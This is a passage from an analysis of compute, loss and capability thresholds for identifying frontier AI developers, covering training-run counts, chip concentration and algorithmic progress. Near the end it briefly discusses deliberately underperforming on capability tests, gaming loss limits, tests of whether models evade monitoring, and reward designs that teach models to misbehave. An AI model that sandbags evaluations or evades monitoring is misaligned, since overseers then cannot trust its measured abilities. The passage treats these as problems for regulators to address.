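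A Chinese developer could be close to this line. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that many Chinese and open-model companies have rivals with ten times more compute. If a company had a tenth of OpenAI's compute and put the same share into its largest run, that run would reach about 10^26. Z.ai is probably well short of that, since Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than Z.ai and MiniMax combined. ByteDance and Alibaba are harder to judge. It would be more surprising for a developer from a third country to reach the line, because Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's notable-model database as of August 2026.

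### Inflection and other developers that stop

Inflection is in the table because of two models from 2023 and early 2024. In November 2023, it reported using 10^25 FLOP to train Inflection-2. The following March, it released Inflection-2.5, which it said took 40% of GPT-4's compute. That would be 8.4×10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, but Epoch AI rounded it up to 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 performed better than Inflection-2. That month, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff. Inflection turned to selling customised AI to businesses and stopped competing to build the largest models.

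A fixed count at 10^25 still includes Inflection more than two years after the departures. The relative count dropped it after eleven months, in February 2025, when Grok-3 raised the line to more than four times Inflection's largest run. The higher line also excluded OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for a time, although they were still training large models, so falling below a relative line doesn't show that a developer has stopped training them.

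Counting only runs from the past year would be a more precise way to remove Inflection, but it could also remove active developers. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6, released in August and September 2025, each used about 4.4×10^24 FLOP, an eighth of the estimate for the previous year's GLM-4-Plus. On those figures, Z.ai would have dropped out of a one-year count at 10^25 FLOP in late 2025. A year later, its GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model for cyber tasks.

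### Whether the forecasts were too high

Kumar and Manning's forecast implies 77 models above 10^25 FLOP and about 24 above 10^26 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI expected around 30 above 10^26 by then, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The published estimates fall far short of both forecasts. Adding GPT-5, Grok 4, Qwen3-Max and GPT-6 Astra to the 33 older models gives 37 above 10^25. At most five of those are above 10^26, even including GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4.

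Undisclosed training compute probably explains most of the gap at 10^25. The count was on course in mid-2025, and Epoch AI observed roughly two new models a month above the line during 2024. Another 18 months at that pace would bring the total to 69. Developers did release many models in that period, but without compute figures, outsiders can't tell which ones crossed the line. Some may also be further-trained versions of older models, which Epoch AI wouldn't count separately, but outsiders can't tell how many without more disclosure.

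An official list may eventually make these developers easier to count. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission must publish and keep updating a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The list could name the developers above 10^25 without revealing their compute, but it would omit models that a developer keeps off the European market.

Some of the shortfall at 10^26 is real. Epoch AI had forecast ten models above that line by the start of 2026, but leading companies spent much of 2025 improving smaller ones. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or under about 6×10^25. Companies had learned to get large gains from post-training, which used so little compute that tripling it added little to the total. Epoch AI expected this pattern to be temporary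 and predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. Astra fits that prediction, but the delay reduced the number of models that could cross 10^26 by the end of 2026.

If only four or five developers have crossed 10^26, a total of 30 models would mean six to eight per developer. That seems too many, given that Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. A total of ten would mean two or three per developer, which is more plausible and close to the average of two per developer above 10^25 at the end of 2024.

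## Whether rising costs will keep the leading group small

In late 2026, the same four or five developers meet both definitions. The number that meet the relative definition will stay that low only if the leaders' compute grows at least as fast as that of the companies behind them. Otherwise, more companies would come to have compute within an order of magnitude of the leader's. The number would fall if the leader's compute grew fast enough to leave some of the current group more than an order of magnitude behind.

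### How quickly a difference in growth changes the count

Let r be a follower's compute as a fraction of the leader's. If the leader's compute grows by a factor g each year and the follower's by a smaller factor f, the follower drops below a fraction a of the leader after t years:

t = log(r/a) / log(g/f)

If the leader grows fourfold each year and the follower threefold, the follower's fraction shrinks by a quarter each year. A follower that starts level with the leader falls to a tenth of the leader's level after eight years (0.75^8 ≈ 0.1). The last two columns of the table reverse the growth rates.

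| Follower's compute at the start | Leader 4x, follower 3x: years until it leaves the band | Leader 3x, follower 4x: years until it enters the band | Leader 3x, follower 4x: years until it draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the leader's | 8.0 | Already inside | Already level |
| One half | 5.6 | Already inside | 2.4 |
| One fifth | 2.4 | Already inside | 5.6 |
| One twentieth | Already outside | 2.4 | 10.4 |
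| One hundredth | Already outside | 8.0 | 16.0 |

Over the first few years of a treaty, a developer's starting point therefore matters more than a modest difference in growth, but a larger difference matters sooner. Suppose the leader's training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the rate for frontier training runs, while a follower's grows only 2.5-fold, the rate at which Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips is rising. The follower's compute as a fraction of the leader's then halves every year, so a follower that starts level with the leader falls below a tenth after about 3.3 years.

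The established leaders have mostly increased their training compute at similar rates. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of top models had grown about fivefold a year at OpenAI, fivefold at Google DeepMind and sevenfold at Meta. The intervals around those figures overlap, so the data don't show that any of the three is growing faster than the others.

### The price of one run

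*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of a frontier model's final training run, counting energy and hardware depreciation, had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. By the same measure, GPT-4 cost $40 million. The paper projected that the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford.

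The projection has held up fairly well. Denain and Wu assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour for a chip with the H100's quoted speed. If such chips run at 40% of that speed, 10^27 operations cost between $1 billion and $2 billion. Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices gave totals about twice as high as their preferred method did, so by that method GPT-6 Astra's run probably cost $500 million to $1 billion.

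Epoch AI's current trend is steeper, with training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, GPT-4's $40 million would grow to more than $3 billion by autumn 2026. The actual figure seems to be lower because the largest run has grown only about threefold a year since GPT-4, instead of fivefold.

Buying the hardware for a training run costs far more than the run itself. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million, twenty times as much as the run. Epoch AI's median scenario has a $200 billion cluster by 2030. A training run that used up the same twentieth of the cluster's value would cost about $10 billion, but few companies could buy the cluster. Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* cites estimates that major American technology companies will invest $791 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts $118 billion.

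A developer that rents computing power needs much less money up front. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. At 40% of its quoted speed, Colossus 1 alone could do 10^27 operations in about 97 days, and the rent for that period would be at most $4 billion. Many large companies and governments could afford that once. Finding that much compute to rent would be harder. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes an industry that can't meet demand for compute even with nearly $700 billion of capital spending in a year.

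### The research behind it

A newcomer with $4 billion and an empty data center would still have to work out what to train. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only around a tenth of it went into the final training runs of released models. Researchers and engineers are also a large expense, accounting for 29% to 49% of the total development cost of the four models, including GPT-4, that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail.

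Followers can avoid some of this expense by learning from the leaders' publications, studying their models or training on those models' answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. If copying lets a company skip many experiments, final training runs should make up a larger share of its research compute.

The figures from Denain and Wu give this idea weak support. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute, including about $32 million on final runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, including about $27 million on final runs. OpenAI outspent MiniMax by 35 to 1 on research compute but by only 15 to 1 on final runs. For Z.ai, the two ratios are much closer, at 23 to 1 and 18 to 1. The share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs, nearly 23%, also depends on an uncertain estimate for its Hailuo video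 models. Without those models, the share falls to about 12%.

Copying the leaders helps a company stay close behind them, but it doesn't show which untested ideas will work at the next scale. A company that wants to overtake the leaders has to pay for more failed experiments of its own. High research costs are therefore a bigger obstacle to leading the field than to staying within a factor of ten of the leaders.

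### Who has the compute

Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates cover all the compute that five American developers used at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving customers. The last column assumes that OpenAI's compute then grows fourfold a year and everyone else's threefold.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 (90% interval) | Share of OpenAI's | Years until it falls below a tenth |
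|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19) | 100% | |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55) | 91% | 7.7 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72) | 68% | 6.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61 to 1.64) | 57% | 6.1 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55 to 0.70) | 35% | 4.4 |

Even with slower growth, all five would stay in the band until 2030 if their largest runs were proportional to their compute. SpaceXAI's position is the least secure because it now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI, and can't train its own models on those chips.

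OpenAI's closest rivals seem to be keeping up with it. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If computing power grew at the same rates as spending, Anthropic would catch up with OpenAI around April 2027. Rising costs therefore don't have to keep the leading group small, provided that several companies can pay them.

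Joining that group is harder. xAI is the most successful newcomer. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and by February 2025 it had the largest known training run. Of the eight developers that first passed 10^25 FLOP in 2024, five show no sign of having reached 10^26 since. A newcomer also has to rent or buy compute in a concentrated market. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. At least two of these companies train frontier models themselves.

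### China's compute gap

China is the most likely source of a sixth or seventh developer. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

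Those figures imply a Chinese total of about 2 million H100 equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI alone used. A company with 9% of that total would have had a tenth of OpenAI's compute. ByteDance or Alibaba could plausibly have had that much, although Epoch AI (2026) began its estimates of individual developers with the largest American ones. A company with 10% of the Chinese total would have been barely inside the band. If its compute then grew threefold a year and OpenAI's fourfold, it would have dropped out within six months.

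On paper, a single Chinese data center is already large enough to meet either definition. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia that has about 81,000 H100 equivalents and cost $6.4 billion. At 40% of its quoted speed for 100 days, it could do 2.8×10^26 operations, which is more than both 10^26 and a tenth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. It would exceed both even at half that efficiency. However, Huawei's chips may be harder to use for one very large run.

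Epoch AI expects the Horinger site in China to have 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028, and Meta's Hyperion site in the United States to have 3.7 million. In 100 days, Horinger could do about 4.9×10^26 operations and Hyperion 1.3×10^28. If Meta used all of Hyperion for one run, a tenth of that run would be more than twice what Horinger could do. Horinger would then fall out of the band, despite having grown by three quarters.

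Chinese developers can't easily make up the difference with domestic chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI attributes the 2028 gap to Nvidia having about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and getting about nine times as much compute from each gigabyte.

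American export policy could change this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations, which favours keeping the controls, calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028. An H200 has about the same quoted speed as an H100, so the sale would more than double China's total AI compute at the end of 2025. Forecasts that only American companies will stay near the frontier therefore depend partly on whether the United States keeps its export controls.

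### What could slow the leaders

The leaders can't outgrow the rest of the industry forever. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, they could grow little faster than the world's supply of chips. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI were dramatically speeding up the economy.

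Money for new data centers is already tighter. A one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build and costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In June 2026, capital spending by the five largest cloud and data-center owners was on course to exceed their operating cash flow within months. They can borrow, however, and Epoch AI concluded in an August case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

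Training runs also can't keep getting longer. A developer usually does better to wait for improved chips and methods than to train for more than about nine months, and Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027. It attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Without that third, measured in orders of magnitude, fivefold growth would fall to about 2.9-fold, unless developers compensated with more chips.

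Slower growth among the leaders would help followers only if the followers could keep growing, and both groups buy from the same suppliers. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much. Companies with fast-growing revenue can pay the higher price, while a start-up or a university gets less compute for the same budget. Shortages of chips and power may therefore slow the leaders' growth while preserving their lead. A shortage of investment would be more likely to narrow the gap, because the biggest plans depend most on it.

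### Why small budgets might nearly catch up

The gap in ability might not keep growing even if the gap in compute does. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that returns to scale diminish so strongly that developers with small, fixed budgets will eventually have models almost as good as the leaders'.

Their argument starts from a scaling law, a formula fitted to past models that relates compute C to loss L, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text:

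L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

More compute shrinks the first term, but the loss never falls below 1.7. Suppose two developers each start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and training methods improve 2.8-fold. One developer keeps its budget fixed, but its effective compute, which counts better methods as extra operations, still grows 3.9-fold a year. The other also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows about 14-fold.

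| Years since the two were level | Leader's compute as a multiple of the fixed-budget developer's | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 46 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 |

The gap in loss peaks after 3.3 years and then closes, although the leader's advantage in compute keeps multiplying. The leader nears the floor first and has little left to gain, while the other developer continues towards the same floor. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap peaks after nine or ten years.

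In this model, the fixed-budget developer falls below a tenth of the leader's compute after 1.8 years and stays below it. The argument therefore doesn't imply that a relative count based on compute will rise. If the argument is right, such a count will leave out developers whose models are nearly as good as those of the developers it includes.

The model assumes that everyone benefits equally from better hardware and training methods, but leading companies keep many of their methods secret, which would slow their followers. It also assumes that all developers train their AI systems to predict the same fixed body of text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the result holds for reinforcement learning, in which an AI system practises tasks and can go beyond imitating people. Reinforcement learning has become much more important.

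Their evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use, the best closed much of the gap to the overall leader on the MMLU-Pro test. But a model that is cheap to run may have been expensive to train. When they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap seemed constant or growing.

The Next Web (2026) reported that private investment in AI was 23 times as high in the United States as in China. Yet in March 2026, the best American model scored 1,503 on a ranking based on users' preferences, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. Under the usual formula for such scores, users would choose the American model about 56% of the time. That lead is small compared with the difference in investment, though users judging answers to everyday questions may not notice a large difference in ability on very hard tasks.

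Whether the gap between developers closes depends on how it is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, proves that under these assumptions the developers' scores must eventually converge on any measure with an upper limit, because both approach the same ceiling. On most measures without a limit, they don't converge. Suppose the leader's model gets 99.9% of individual steps right and a follower's gets 99%. A test of single steps shows a gap of less than one percentage point. On a task with 100 steps, where one mistake ruins the result, the leader succeeds 90% of the time and the follower 37%. The longest task that each can finish half the time is about 690 steps for the leader and 69 for the follower.

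The relevant measure for a treaty depends on the danger. A model that can already reliably help a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon may gain little at that task from further improvement. Similarly, a cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so the champion would lose to a supercomputer just the same. Fogelson and colleagues expect many developers with small budgets to reach abilities of this kind eventually, whatever the leaders spend. At the growth rates in the 2025 paper, a budget that covers 1% of a leader's training run today would, in about 3.4 years, buy a model as capable as the one that run produces.

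Success in cyberattacks depends more on how the attacker compares with the defender, so a follower could improve every year and still fail against defenders with better models. Fogelson and colleagues also warn that gaps usually widen before they close, even on measures with a ceiling. Evidence that the leaders are pulling ahead in 2026 would therefore fit both lasting concentration and eventual convergence.

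## Whether training compute still shows which developers are capable

Fixed and frontier-relative thresholds both usually count the arithmetic operations used in training, although they are meant to address concerns about what a model can do. Training compute becomes a less reliable guide to capability as developers learn to get more capability from each operation, and some developers are much better at this than others. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which puts those models below the thresholds in California's and New York's laws.

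### How fast training methods improve

Algorithmic progress is improvement in training methods that lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. It includes better model designs, training data and ways of adjusting the weights. Researchers usually express it as the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year.

A widely used 2024 estimate from Epoch AI is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in predicting text halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used test results instead of text prediction and found somewhat faster progress, though broadly in line with earlier work.

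In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with different combinations of the two and gave them ten fairly easy tests. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

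That is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range, but the largest of these runs used only 10^19 FLOP, about a hundred-millionth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little for small runs and much more for large ones. The leading companies may therefore be improving faster than these experiments suggest.

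Suppose a developer trained a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2023. If the compute needed to match that model falls by a factor of three each year, matching it in 2026 takes 10^25 / 3³, or about 3.7×10^23 FLOP. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate.

| Annual algorithmic progress | Compute needed in 2026 to match a 10^25 FLOP run from 2023 |
|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.7×10^24 |
| 3-fold | 3.7×10^23 |
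| 5.3-fold | 6.7×10^22 |

The middle figure is close to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, that much compute would cost roughly $400,000 to $800,000. If the threshold stayed at 10^25 FLOP, all three runs would fall below it.

Developers behind the frontier may reduce the compute they need even faster, because they can copy methods that others discovered. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score, and GPT-5 scores 150. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scores 144.7, while Grok 3, released seven months earlier, scores 138.7. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's model took about 3.8×10^24 FLOP, roughly 1/120 of the compute used for Grok 3.

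The comparison with Grok 3 overstates DeepSeek's reduction in compute, though, because Grok 3 was a weak model for its size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in the same month as Grok 3 and scored 141.6, using an estimated 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26 FLOP. Compared with Claude, DeepSeek used 3 to 26 times less training compute seven months later, while threefold annual progress would predict only 1.9 times less. This is a single comparison, the estimate of Claude's compute is very uncertain, and some of the gain may come from training on other companies' outputs or preparing for the tests. Still, it suggests that relying on the average rate of progress would underestimate how quickly a good follower can catch up.

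### Why the leaders gain too

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that cheaper training doesn't by itself bring followers level with the leader. The paper considers cheaper hardware and better methods together. It describes an access effect, in which more organisations can afford to reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which every organisation can reach a higher level than before. The biggest spenders also benefit from the performance effect, so they can discover new capabilities first and keep their lead while older capabilities spread.

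If training efficiency triples each year, a developer that uses 10^25 FLOP in 2026 can train a model that would have taken 2.7×10^26 FLOP in 2023. A leader that uses 10^27 FLOP can train one that would have taken 2.7×10^28. The smaller developer has passed the 2023 leaders, but the current leader still uses 100 times as much compute.

The access effect makes a fixed level of capability spread faster than a fixed level of compute. Take a follower that begins with 1/R of the compute in the leader's current run. If its own compute grows by a factor f each year and methods improve by a factor e, the waiting times are:

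Years to match the leader's current compute = log(R) / log(f)

Years to match the leader's current capability = log(R) / log(f × e)

The table gives the results for a follower that starts with a hundredth of the leader's compute, when methods improve threefold a year.

| Growth in the follower's compute | Years to match the compute | Years to match the capability |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 4.2 |
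| 2-fold a year | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| 4-fold a year | 3.3 | 1.9 |

The difference is largest for developers whose budgets grow slowly. A university or small company that never buys another chip stays below a fixed compute threshold, but it can match the capability associated with that threshold in a little over four years.

A relative compute threshold doesn't reflect efficiency gains that all developers share, because these leave the ratio between any two developers unchanged. But it can misclassify developers whose methods differ in efficiency. Suppose efficiency triples each year, and a follower has a fifth of the leader's compute and methods that are a year behind. The follower has the equivalent of only a fifteenth of the leader's compute, yet a threshold of one tenth would include it. The same threshold would exclude a developer with a twentieth of the leader's compute, even though unusually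 good methods could let it build an equally good model.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic considers itself one of these efficient developers. On December 4, 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute needed to train Claude. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that some used considerably less. He attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms and said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss some strong models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) reported his remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

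Anthropic has an interest in this argument, because it has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 since June. But McCandlish thinks the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and publishing the information helps competitors. Anthropic can't see its rivals' figures, so how its efficiency compares with theirs is only its belief.

The disclosure gives no figures for individual models, and since it says only "most", the largest ones could be above the line. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports McCandlish's clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning, so the low figures don't come from leaving out later training. Vladimir Nesov replies that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 FLOP. In a rough calculation whose inputs are both guesses,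 Nesov supposes that Claude Fable 5 took 3×10^26 FLOP and that methods have since become three times as efficient, in which case a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it.

Anthropic's place among the four or five developers above 10^26 is therefore less certain than its hardware suggested. One run above 10^26 is enough to qualify, but the only published estimate that puts an Anthropic run above that level is a speculative one for Claude Opus 4, from 2025. If all of Anthropic's runs were below 10^26, a fixed threshold at that level would exclude it, and a relative threshold of one tenth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute, or nearly 10^26, might exclude it too. Excluding Anthropic would not make sense under either definition, because its best models compete with OpenAI's.

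Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects the problem to get worse. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese AI publication 机器之心 (Synced), reports that he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if nothing limited the speed of its research. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

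An easy improvement would be to count developers by their total computing power instead of their largest training run. Anthropic had about 68% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, so it would be well above a relative threshold of one tenth. Total computing power would be a worse guide to the capability of companies that use most of their chips to serve customers, and it wouldn't help identify small developers with excellent methods.

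### Models with the same loss and different abilities

If the number of training operations is a poor measure, the next candidate is the pre-training loss that those operations reduce. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pre-training losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that developers should use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. Loss reflects better data and algorithms as well as more compute, so a developer can't avoid a loss-based limit just by training more efficiently.

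In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied by publishing Anthropic's figures and explaining why those figures alone wouldn't work as a limit. The capability scores in the next table come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
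| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses are almost the same. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Ranking models by training compute can produce the same kind of error. GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute than GPT-5, which scores 13 points higher on Epoch AI's version of the index.

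Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Claude's losses look far lower than OpenAI's only because the two companies use different data and units. Anthropic's models also split text into more tokens per word, according to Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Each token is then easier to predict, which lowers the loss per token without making the model better. A shared threshold would need a common test text and a common unit, such as loss per character.

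Kaplan treats a low loss as evidence that a model has at least a certain level of ability. A model with a high loss may still have that ability, because later training may have added it. Similarly, a very large training run is a good reason to check whether a company is a capable developer, but a small run doesn't rule it out.

The relationship between loss and capability has also changed over time. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's pre-training loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so most of the company's progress in that period came from training after the pre-training stage. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen seven times as fast since, at 0.156 a year. Growth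 in capability scores has not sped up nearly as much. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's loss curve is partly a measurement artefact, although Mowshowitz doubts it.

A loss limit would also be easy to game. According to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's argument, a developer could change the last stage of pre-training to make the loss look worse without making the finished model worse. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the developer would sacrifice almost nothing. The limit might also push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave.

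### Compute that the usual total leaves out

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) observes that early frontier laws assumed AI would become more capable through bigger pre-training runs. When it was written, companies were already turning to other methods. In an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI estimates that pre-training took 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act.

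Reinforcement learning has weakened the link between training compute and capability. OpenAI's o1, probably built on GPT-4o, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48%. On hard mathematics problems, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o 50%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and Epoch AI thinks the same amount of additional pre-training would have made almost no difference. If GPT-4o had taken 4×10^25 FLOP, for example, the total for o1 would have been at most 4.4×10^25, and a threshold at either 10^25 or 10^26 would have treated the two models identically.

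This weakness may partly go away as reinforcement learning uses more compute. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, so it could soon make up most of the total. If it grew from a tenth of a model's pre-training compute to an equal amount, the total would nearly double, and developers that rely on compute-heavy reinforcement learning would show up in the figures again. The total would still be an imprecise measure of capability, because an operation in one stage doesn't produce the same gain as an operation in the other.

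Distillation is harder to capture with a compute measure, because part of the compute went into training another model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Most rules count only the student's training run. If the same company trained the teacher, a regulator can find the earlier run in that company's records. A follower that trains on answers from a rival's model has no record of the earlier run, although its own model depends on it.

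Synthetic data also complicates the measurement of training compute. Microsoft trained phi-4 on text that GPT-4o had produced, and generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training phi-4. The EU's AI Act counts this compute, but Biden's executive order did not. Neither counts compute used for reward models, the separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning.

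A trained model can also do more when its user lets it reason for longer or gives it tools such as web search or a coding environment. OpenAI's o3 does significantly better on tests when it has tools, with no change in training compute. A developer's ability therefore depends partly on how many chips it has available to run the model, and on software that any competent team can build around it.

Like Heim and Koessler, Epoch AI values training compute as a measure that developers can plan and outsiders can check, and it doesn't conclude that regulators should abandon it. It also expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the developers that spend the most. These are good reasons to use compute as a first filter, but much weaker reasons to rely on a list that treats every developer below the threshold as incapable.

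### Defining the frontier by capability

A third position is to measure capability directly. The Center for Data Innovation wants a legal definition based on dangerous capabilities, and McCandlish wants rules to consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research. Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a general capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models. Anthropic still supports a compute threshold of 10^25 as a first filter.

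The general score would probably resemble the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. They assume that a model with capability C gets this score on a test of difficulty D:

Score = σ(α × (C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and α controls how steeply the score rises. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty gets 50%. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests, which lets them compare two models that have no tests in common.

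The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not true. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a coding test and worse on one that uses images. A model with an average score could similarly be exceptionally good at biology. The units are also arbitrary, because the formula fits equally well if every value is shifted or stretched. A rule that covers developers "within ten points of the leader" therefore has no clear meaning until someone shows how a ten-point gap changes what models can do.

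A bigger problem for an international limit is that a capability threshold can't stop a training run in advance. The best models may also be unavailable to outside testers. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3, while its best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. An estimate of the leader's position based on public models would have been almost seven points too low.

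Developers might also try to score badly on purpose. Kaplan argues that this is harder than spoiling a loss figure, because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie to its auditors. Having to sell a worse product only deters developers with customers, so a government laboratory that keeps its model secret could hide its ability without losing sales.

A capability threshold can be fixed or relative, so measuring capability instead of compute doesn't settle the dispute between the two. The SB 1047 clause about 2024-level performance set a fixed threshold, while the Frontier Model Forum uses a relative one by comparing models with those already in wide use. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and a threshold set in that range would also be fixed. OpenAI's internal model had already reached 0.732 in November. At the recent rate of decline,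 the company's models would enter that range in about two and a half months.

Epoch AI's capability scores through mid-December 2025 show how the two kinds of threshold behave. The next table counts developers instead of models.

| Capability threshold | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | Mid-December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
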